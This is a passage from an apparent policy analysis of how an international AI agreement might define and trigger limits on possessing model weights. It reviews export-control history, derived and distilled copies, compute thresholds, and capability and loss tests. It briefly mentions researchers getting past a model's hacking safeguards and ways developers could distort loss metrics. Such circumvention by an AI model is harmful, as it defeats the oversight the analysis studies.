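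However, a government that keeps a stolen copy on an obscure university server can pretend not to have known about it when inspectors find it. The rule could limit this by also covering copies the party should have known about, and by treating whoever paid for the chips as knowing about any copy run on them at large scale.

### How American export law treated weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department created an export-control entry for the "parameters" of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defines parameters as "any value learned during training". It sets no minimum number of parameters, so on a literal reading a single weight would count, and nobody could avoid the controls by sending the file in parts.

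Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, move them between foreign countries or transfer them to someone else within one. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Officials said that a single leak could be permanent, because copies could be sent anywhere at once, and they planned to refuse most applications. Companies with headquarters in the United States or eighteen friendly jurisdictions could store weights almost anywhere outside China and the other embargoed destinations without a licence if they met security conditions. Permission to store weights in a foreign cloud therefore depended on the company's headquarters and security as well as the server's location.

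The entry did not cover models that anyone could download, and it placed no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface. It also left companies free to keep any model domestically. It regulated transfers of model files, but a possession limit could use the same definitions with a different scope.

No exporter ever had to obey the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the month compliance was due to begin, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". A year later, the department went much further than the rule had. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models, after reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards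 on the models' hacking abilities. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone.

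Commerce had used such private letters before, usually to restrict dealings with particular buyers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown considered it new that Commerce treated the model itself as the controlled item, where the 2025 rule had covered only weights, and that it treated remote access as a "release" of that item. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the change as a move from controlling transfers of sensitive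 technology to controlling "the mere usage" of models. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

A second letter on June 26 let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the export control on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards by then and planned to restore access the next day.

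The episode shows the difference between controlling a model and holding its weights about as clearly as a real case can. The government could decide who used the models, while Anthropic had the weights throughout. If possession were defined by control, the United States government might have counted as possessing Mythos for eighteen days. A definition based on use would have counted millions of customers as possessors on June 11 but not on June 12. The order took effect quickly because a known company ran the service and obeyed, and neither condition would hold for a stolen copy.

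In November 2026 Commerce moved the control again, this time to the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the 2025 rule, which removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for chips bound for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million points on the American scale of chip performance. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of the invented model. A Chinese company could rent fewer chips than that and run a stolen frontier model on them without triggering the new rule.

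### Fine-tuned, compressed and merged copies

Software can check whether two files are identical by comparing short fingerprints computed from them. Changing one weight in a trillion changes a model's fingerprint. If a possession limit listed models by fingerprint, a thief could evade it by editing a copy, so the definition has to cover models derived from a listed model as well as exact copies.

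If one missile of a type had an intermediate range, the INF Treaty covered every missile of that type, and inspectors could tell types apart partly by their length and diameter. Model weights have no such physical features, so the 2025 export rule relied on training history, adding the operations of the original training run to those of all later training. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP therefore still counted as one after a little fine-tuning, and a thief could not avoid the rule by altering the weights.

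Compressing a model also leaves its training compute count unchanged. Storing each weight in half a byte does not undo any of the training, and the rounded weights are still recognisably the learned ones. Extreme compression ruins a model, but a rule based on ancestry would still count it. The INF Treaty let each side keep a few disabled missiles in museums. A similar exemption for ruined models would require a test of what a model can still do, which is a different trigger from training compute.

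Merging averages the weights of two or more models that share a design, often fine-tuned versions of the same parent. The merged model can combine its parents' skills. For models with a trillion weights, merging takes a few trillion FLOP, which an H100 could do in well under a second once the weights were in memory. Simple averaging involves no optimisation, so it would arguably not count as training under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The export rule's notes do not mention merging, but the rule's principle of counting no operation twice suggests a sensible method, which is to add up the parents' training compute and count any training they share only once.

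The rule's boldest provision concerned distillation. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, its whole training run counted too. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and takes 30 per cent of the data from the unpublished answers of a closed model trained with 10^26. Under the rule, the new model counts as over 10^26 FLOP. If the share were nine per cent, it would count as 10^24.

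That would let a possession limit cover the distillation that American agencies attributed to six Chinese companies, but it would make the limit less accurate. A distilled model may be far weaker than its teacher, so the number it inherits can overstate its capability. Applying the ten per cent line would also require the training data, which a developer accused of copying has a strong reason to withhold. Fine-tuned copies are easier to identify because most of their weights stay close to the parent's, and an inspector who has both files can compare them.

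### A draft clause

A clause that follows these choices might read:

An agreement could define a party as possessing a model if the party, or any person or body under its jurisdiction or control, including military and intelligence bodies, has the model's weights in a form that can run, or can obtain them in that form on demand. Anyone with the key to encrypted weights would count as having the weights, and holders who have agreed to combine their parts of a file would each count as having the whole file. A model would include any weights made from its weights by further training, compression, merging or other means, and any model that got more than a tenth of its training from the original's unpublished outputs. Using a model through a service that keeps the weights would not count as possession. A party that found weights it could not reasonably have known about would not be in breach if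 it reported and deleted them within seven days.

The threshold that makes a model subject to the limit would go in a separate article, since parties will want to revise it more often than the definition.

Paragraph 2 would prohibit a useful safeguard. Two rivals might want to lock a model above the threshold with a key split between them, so that neither could open it alone. Because they would have agreed to combine their halves, the paragraph would treat each of them as possessing the model. Deleting the sentence about agreements would fix this, but it would also let two allies use the same arrangement to evade the limit.

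Paragraph 3 is too broad in marginal cases. A merged model that took one per cent of its weights from an over-threshold parent would count forever, as would every model made from it. Drafters could set a minimum share, but a model does not gain abilities in proportion to the weights it takes, and even a small share could pass on a dangerous skill.

Paragraph 4 does not stop a state from renting an over-threshold model from a company outside the agreement. The state's whole army could use the model without the state counting as possessing it. Only a separate clause on running models or buying access to them would cover this.

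Sealed chips on foreign soil remain the hardest case. Paragraph 1 makes the host's state responsible for usable copies on its territory, and paragraph 2 excuses it when someone else has the key. If the key is inside a chip in a building that the state's police can enter, the state's responsibility depends on whether its engineers can open the chip without destroying the key. The parties may not know that when they sign, and the answer could change with each new generation of hardware.

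## Training compute as the trigger for a possession limit

A possession limit needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. Most drafters who need one base it on training compute. This is simple for a planned training run, because the developer can calculate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

An existing model's training compute is already fixed. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, every copy is over the threshold, no matter who has it or how few chips they own. But a weight file contains only the result of training, not the amount of compute used, and two files of the same size can come from training runs that differ a hundredfold in compute. Whoever applies the limit has to get the figure from someone's records or estimate it.

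### Estimating the compute behind a found model

When a model has been stolen, its training records usually exist, but the original owner holds them. Inspectors can compare the copy with the owner's model to establish that one came from the other, then use the owner's training logs to determine how much compute the training used. This requires the owner to let inspectors, some of them perhaps from the thief's country, examine its weights and logs.

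Training compute is harder to estimate for a model with no known relative. Its holder may offer records, but a state that trained a model in secret has a strong incentive to falsify them. Inspectors would have to work from the model file, where they can count the weights and see from the layout how many the model uses for each fragment of text. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training took six FLOP per weight in use for each fragment of training text. The one figure inspectors would still need is the number of fragments the model was trained on.

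DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model to check this method of estimating training compute. The model has 671 billion weights, uses about 37 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text), and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10^24. An inspector who assumed that the model used all its weights for each token would get 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times too much.

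The amount of text is a bigger source of error because developers choose very different amounts. Meta trained the largest of its first LLaMA models, in early 2023, on about 22 fragments per weight. A comment under the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* gives 120 per weight in use as a plausible figure for the largest recent models. For the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta used more than 15 trillion fragments, or nearly 1,900 per weight. An inspector who found that model's file and assumed 22 fragments per weight would estimate 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft starts to monitor training, when the real figure is about 7 × 10^23.

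These errors matter less for very large models and low thresholds. A model that uses a trillion weights for each fragment passes 10^24 FLOP after 170 billion fragments, or a sixth of a fragment per weight, and nobody could train a useful model of that size on so little text. Inspectors could therefore be confident that the hypothetical model exceeded a 10^24 FLOP threshold, but they could not tell whether it exceeded 10^26. Training it on 17 fragments per weight, as in the original example, would take almost exactly 10^26 FLOP, and training it on 120 would take seven times as much.

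Reinforcement learning makes the estimate less accurate, because it can add a great deal of compute without changing the number of weights. Inspectors might instead estimate compute from the model's performance. Developers have measured how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, and use these curves to forecast the results of large runs. But the curves hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out. An inspector using curves from two years ago would overestimate the developer's compute.

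Outsiders already seem to have overestimated the compute used to train some models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has the training logs. The outsiders had neither the logs nor the weights, and an inspector with the weights would do somewhat better.

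Nuclear arms control faced a similar difficulty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, one of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite for numerical caps, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side had to infer the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic signals. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried the signals better than the rock in Nevada and made the explosions look larger than they were. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on measurements at the test sites.

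For a model, the equivalent would be a record that the chips make during training. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers would report the compute behind every model above 10^25 FLOP, at first as good-faith estimates each quarter. Later, security features in the chips would sign a proof of the code, data and compute used in a run, and the compute total would accompany each of the model's outputs.

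Signed proofs of training compute would let holders of future models show that their models are under the threshold. Models trained before there are chips that can sign them would have no such proof, and a thief could leave the proof behind. Drafters could respond by presuming that a model without a verifiable record is over the threshold if a reasonable estimate puts it there, unless the holder shows otherwise. That presumption would also apply to a university laboratory that had kept poor records of a run below the threshold.

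### Where existing texts draw the line

Of the proposals so far, the 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil, printed in full in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), comes closest to a compute-based possession limit. Miotti later contributed to *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Koopmanschap and Barten include in their comparison of thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could build a "pause button" for large training runs. The European Union's AI Act also uses compute, to identify general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on large training runs until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

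| Text | Banned above | Licensed, monitored or reported above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
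| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reports above 10^18 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, as an initial ceiling | None | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No ban | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | No ban | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s |

The highest proposed limit on training compute is a million times the lowest. If each training ban became a possession limit, the hypothetical model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, would be illegal to hold under the thresholds proposed by Miotti and Wasil, MIRI, and Al Ramiah and colleagues. It would be legal under *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, whose thresholds are ten times its training compute.

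The same compute threshold can cover different training runs, depending on how operations are counted. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Scher and colleagues count either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Under their rule, a run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers would be exactly at the 10^24 threshold. If the parties to Miotti and Wasil's treaty converted operations in proportion to their length in bits, the same run would count as 2.5 × 10^23, a quarter of the ban's threshold.

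The thresholds also apply to different acts. Miotti and Wasil's ban explicitly covers possession. Aguirre caps the total compute behind any output of a model, so a company or agency that ran a stolen model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP would break the cap with its first answer, but one that only stored the file would not. His cap on computing speed would not constrain a thief either, because it is set at 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, and the hypothetical model runs on sixteen.

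### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation is the easiest way to get a capable model with low recorded training compute, because the new model, or student, benefits from its teacher's training without repeating it. To address this, the appendixes to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* give a rule that counts every computation that could have changed the model if its result had been different. The count covers training, fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any other model that produced some of the data. It goes back only as far as the point where a human significantly changed the input, and it excludes trial models that a human examined and discarded.

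Suppose the hypothetical model, which has a trillion weights and was trained with 10^26 FLOP, is the teacher for a smaller student model. The student has 100 billion weights and trains on 1.7 trillion tokens, all generated by the teacher.

- Training the student takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per fragment, or about 10^24 FLOP in total.
- Writing the text takes the teacher 2 × 10^12 FLOP per fragment, or 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.
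- The teacher's own training took 10^26 FLOP.

The student's total is about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of its own training run. Under a possession limit of 10^25 FLOP, possessing the student would be legal if the parties counted only its own run, but illegal under Aguirre's rule.

The American export rule of 2025, which has a ten per cent threshold, would treat this student the same way. The two rules give different results when the teacher's answers make up only a small share of the student's training text. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, the American developers would have had evidence only from their own side of the transaction. They could see how many questions each account asked, but not what the askers did with the answers. If a developer's logs showed ten million suspicious answers of a thousand fragments each,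 that would be ten billion fragments, or 0.6 per cent of the student's training text in the example. The American rule would not count them, while Aguirre's would add the teacher's full 10^26 FLOP to the student's total.

Aguirre's approach is harder to evade, but it can count compute from too many models. The web now contains a great deal of unedited text written by models, so a small model trained on a web crawl could inherit the compute of every model whose answers were in it. If ten unrelated models of 10^26 FLOP had each contributed a few pages, the small model's total would reach 10^27, where Aguirre's ban begins. The exception for significant human changes would cover an article that someone wrote with a chatbot's help and then reworked, but not an answer that someone pasted into a forum. A workable treaty would need a minimum share, as the American rule had, below which text from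 other models didn't count. But a distiller could stay just below that minimum, and text from the last stage of training can shape a model far more than its share of the total suggests.

Inspectors who find a model file cannot apply either rule without the training data. They could query the student model and compare its outputs with the teacher's, which might show that distillation took place but would show little about how much.

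### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. MIRI's post on thresholds cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that more recent data suggests a faster rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked many tests into a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimated a reduction of about sixfold a year. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today takes C / r^t after t years.

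If a capability takes 10^24 FLOP of training compute today and that amount falls threefold each year, it would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. If the amount falls sixfold each year, it would take about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years for the 10^24 FLOP run. After two years of progress, they could reach the same capability in about 81 days at the slower rate and 20 days at the faster one. The compute needed would drop below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft first requires a report, after 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

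A fixed ban would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after publication. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years later would match one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. That exceeds MIRI's estimates for two near-frontier models of 2025, about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI also proposes restricting research on algorithms, which should slow these gains in a way that a possession limit alone would not.

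In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan stated that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, had written on X that many runs used far fewer. A possession limit at 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and in the 2025 export rule, would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year.

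In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair reading, and it would mean a high threshold still has some use. The worry remains for the other models. If "far less" means something like 10^25 FLOP, about 2,500 H100s could finish a run in four months, and Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 or more.

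A possession limit based on training compute also has a problem that a training limit does not. It would eventually ban old models but allow new ones that are equally capable, because the compute needed to match a model falls over time. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would still be over a 10^25 limit in 2030, but a developer could then match it with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or 8 × 10^22 if it improved sixfold.

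Drafters could correct for algorithmic progress by scaling a model's training compute according to the year it was trained. If 2026 is the base year and efficiency triples each year, 10^24 FLOP spent in 2028 would count as 9 × 10^24. But a model file records neither the training date nor the compute used, and the parties would have to agree on the rate of progress. After two years, estimates of threefold and sixfold annual progress already produce adjusted figures that differ by a factor of four.

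The simpler remedy is to lower the threshold from time to time. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires a review at least once a year because they expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to develop or possess dangerous systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model needed. Regulators would need the power to act quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

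Lowering the threshold for a training limit affects only unfinished runs, whereas lowering it for a possession limit would outlaw files that their owners obtained lawfully. Each review would raise the question of what to do with those files, and their owners would lobby against every change. The threshold would also have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^21 after 6.3 years at the threefold annual rate, or 3.9 years at the sixfold rate. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in about eighteen hours.

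### Compute as a first filter

The usual arguments for compute thresholds were made for limits on training, and some do not apply to limits on possession. Training compute is still a rough indicator of a model's capability. But knowing it before training is no longer an advantage, because the model already exists. Monitoring chips also provides no information about training runs that ended before monitoring began, and someone who steals a model needs almost none of the resources its developer used.

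MIRI would prefer thresholds based on capability, but explains that nobody can know what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. This is the strongest argument for basing a training limit on compute, but it barely applies to a possession limit, because inspectors with access to a finished model could test it.

Training compute still has advantages as a trigger for models that already exist. A developer can declare how much compute it used without showing anyone the weights, whereas testing requires access to the model. Inspectors can also classify a dangerous model without getting the best performance out of it. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot cover unknown ways of failing. A model trained with an enormous amount of compute deserves suspicion even if it has passed every existing test.

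Critics reply that the suspicion often falls on the wrong models. Aguirre, who relies on compute caps himself, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and concedes that a cap would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. Lawyers at LawAI, a think tank, use the term "governance misspecification" for the general failure, in which a legal rule relies on a measurable stand-in that technological change then makes unreliable.

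These criticisms are stronger against using compute to make the final decision than against using it as a first step, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, defends. The EU AI Act uses compute as a first step. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. Scher and colleagues also allow for error in both directions. Their technical body can exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it can pause a monitored training run below the ban threshold if the model shows worrying capabilities. A possession limit has no run to pause, so it would need a way to cover finished models below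 the threshold, including any distilled to get under it.

A 2025 proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment would instead apply rules to developers according to their total annual spending on AI research or on compute. This suits companies that train many models and keep valuable algorithmic secrets, and it avoids arguments about how much compute went into any one model. It does little to limit possession, though, because an intelligence service with a stolen frontier model may spend almost nothing on AI research.

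A count of training compute also leaves out the compute a holder uses to run the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Results it had published in March 2026 suggested that modest limits understate what models can do in hacking tasks. With sixteen H100s, a thief could get at most about 280 million tokens of output a day from the hypothetical model, and could use them all on a single target. A state with ten thousand chips and the same model could attack hundreds of targets at that intensity, even though both copies have the same training compute.

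## Tested capability as the trigger for a possession limit

Scher and colleagues fell back on FLOP for their training limits because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Once a model exists, its abilities can be tested. An inspector running the hypothetical model on sixteen chips can give it tasks and count how many it completes, without seeing any training records.

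A capability threshold also stays useful for longer than a compute threshold. A model that can carry out a serious cyberattack exceeds the capability threshold whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^23, so better algorithms do not weaken the limit, and equally capable models are treated the same regardless of when they were trained. However, test results have large errors and depend on how much effort the testers put in.

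### What testers can measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. Its staff measure how long skilled people take on software tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the model's chance of success at each task length. The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

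Measurements of a model's time horizon have wide margins of error. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's long-run trend was one doubling of the horizon every six to seven months, and at that rate the interval covers roughly two years of progress. For the next model, Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quoted a METR researcher's warning that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

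A cautious drafter might prefer the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. On METR's curve this equals h × 4^(−1/b), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is the slope. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. If a later version does better on long tasks, raising h to six hours and flattening the slope to 0.6, its 80 per cent horizon falls to 36 minutes. The model could therefore drop below a legal threshold by becoming more capable.

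Time horizons also cover only some skills. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Results on tidy test problems may also be a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, measured at 80 per cent success, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

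The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure that uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, gives each model a capability C, and predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). It then finds the values of D, a and C that best fit all the known results. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

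Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. This interval is much narrower than METR's for Opus 4.5, partly because the index draws on many more results, but a high score does not mean a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on the index.

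Most parties would care more about particular dangers than about general ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The testers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate. People vary a lot, so small trials give imprecise results. If 20 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it, the measured gain is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 points to 38. That result would not show whether the model falls under a treaty that bans models with a gain above 10 points.

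Cyber skills are easier to test, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the strongest models succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours, when each attempt can use 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to roughly 14 hours.

### Pretraining loss

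In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and described the idea's weaknesses.

Before any reinforcement learning, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the fragment that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p). A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 per cent. An inspector can measure loss quickly. At the speed assumed earlier, sixteen H100s could run ten million fragments through the hypothetical model in under an hour.

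oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index called AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A possession limit that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would ban GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, whose effect pretraining loss does not measure.

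Developers can also distort a model's measured loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch a trick this crude, but the three are worried about subtler ones. Even without cheating, losses are hard to compare between companies, which split text into fragments in different ways and train on different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI measured its loss on a held-out sample of its own code, so no rival can repeat the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

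A fixed loss threshold would be hard to choose because models are improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that, on OpenAI's data, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A threshold set 0.05 below the best existing model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one.

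Loss is useful for a possession limit, but only as a supplement to capability tests. Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A model that a state steals straight from pretraining does badly on most practical tests, but a fairly small amount of further training could make it very capable. Loss would help an inspector spot such a model.

### A clause built on a reference model

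An agreement could limit models by comparison with a reference model instead of by absolute score, with a clause such as "No party shall hold a model that exceeds reference model R on test set T." R would be the strongest model that the parties are willing to let anyone hold, and T would be a set of tasks on which inspectors test both models under the same conditions.

The reference clause has an advantage over a number such as "a time horizon of eight hours" because it only needs to establish which of two models is better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for an AI barely rises with length. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon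 to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, and a treaty margin of "twice the permitted horizon" would allow a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others. The reference clause also needs no data on how long tasks take people. METR says its figures could shift by a quarter or more depending on how it handles that data.

Comparing two models on the same tasks also reduces the error. METR has similarly found that errors in comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than errors in the horizons themselves. Suppose T has 200 tasks. Model M solves 110 and R solves 100, with 80 tasks that both solve, 30 that only M solves and 20 that only R solves. The tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out, and the 95 per cent margin on the ten-task difference is about 14 tasks. If testers had given each model a separate set of 200 tasks, the margin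 would have been about 20. M's ten-task lead is still within the smaller margin, so the test can't show that M exceeds R. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, M would lead by 40 with a margin of 28, and the inspectors could call it a breach.

"Exceeds" could refer to a model's average score over T or to its score on any part of T. If it refers to the average, a model that is mediocre at everything except virology would not trigger the limit. If it refers to any part, false alarms become more likely. With five separate subjects and a one in twenty chance of a false alarm in each, a model no better than R would trigger the limit about 23 per cent of the time.

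The clause fails more completely if the test saturates. If R solves all 200 tasks, no model can exceed its score, and the agreement would permit every later model, however dangerous. In May 2026, when METR added its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours with its existing tasks. To prevent saturation, the parties would have to keep adding tasks that R fails and run R on each new set. Someone would therefore have to keep R's weights and lend them to the inspectors for as long as the agreement lasts. An open-weight model would be the simplest choice for R, because every party could check its scores.

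### How a file can cross the line without changing

Under a capability trigger, a model's status can change even if no one modifies the model, whereas under a compute trigger it can change only if someone trains the model further or the parties move the threshold.

Suppose a possession limit applies to models with an 80 per cent cyber horizon of at least three hours. AISI found that one recent frontier model had a horizon of about 40 minutes when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, and about four hours when it could use 50 million. Whether the limit covers this model therefore depends on the token budget used in the test. A thief could easily supply the larger budget. Sixteen H100s could produce about 280 million tokens a day from the hypothetical model, enough for five such attempts.

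The extra budget matters most for hard tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and no model with a budget under 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. On a medical benchmark, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, this is because extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running code.

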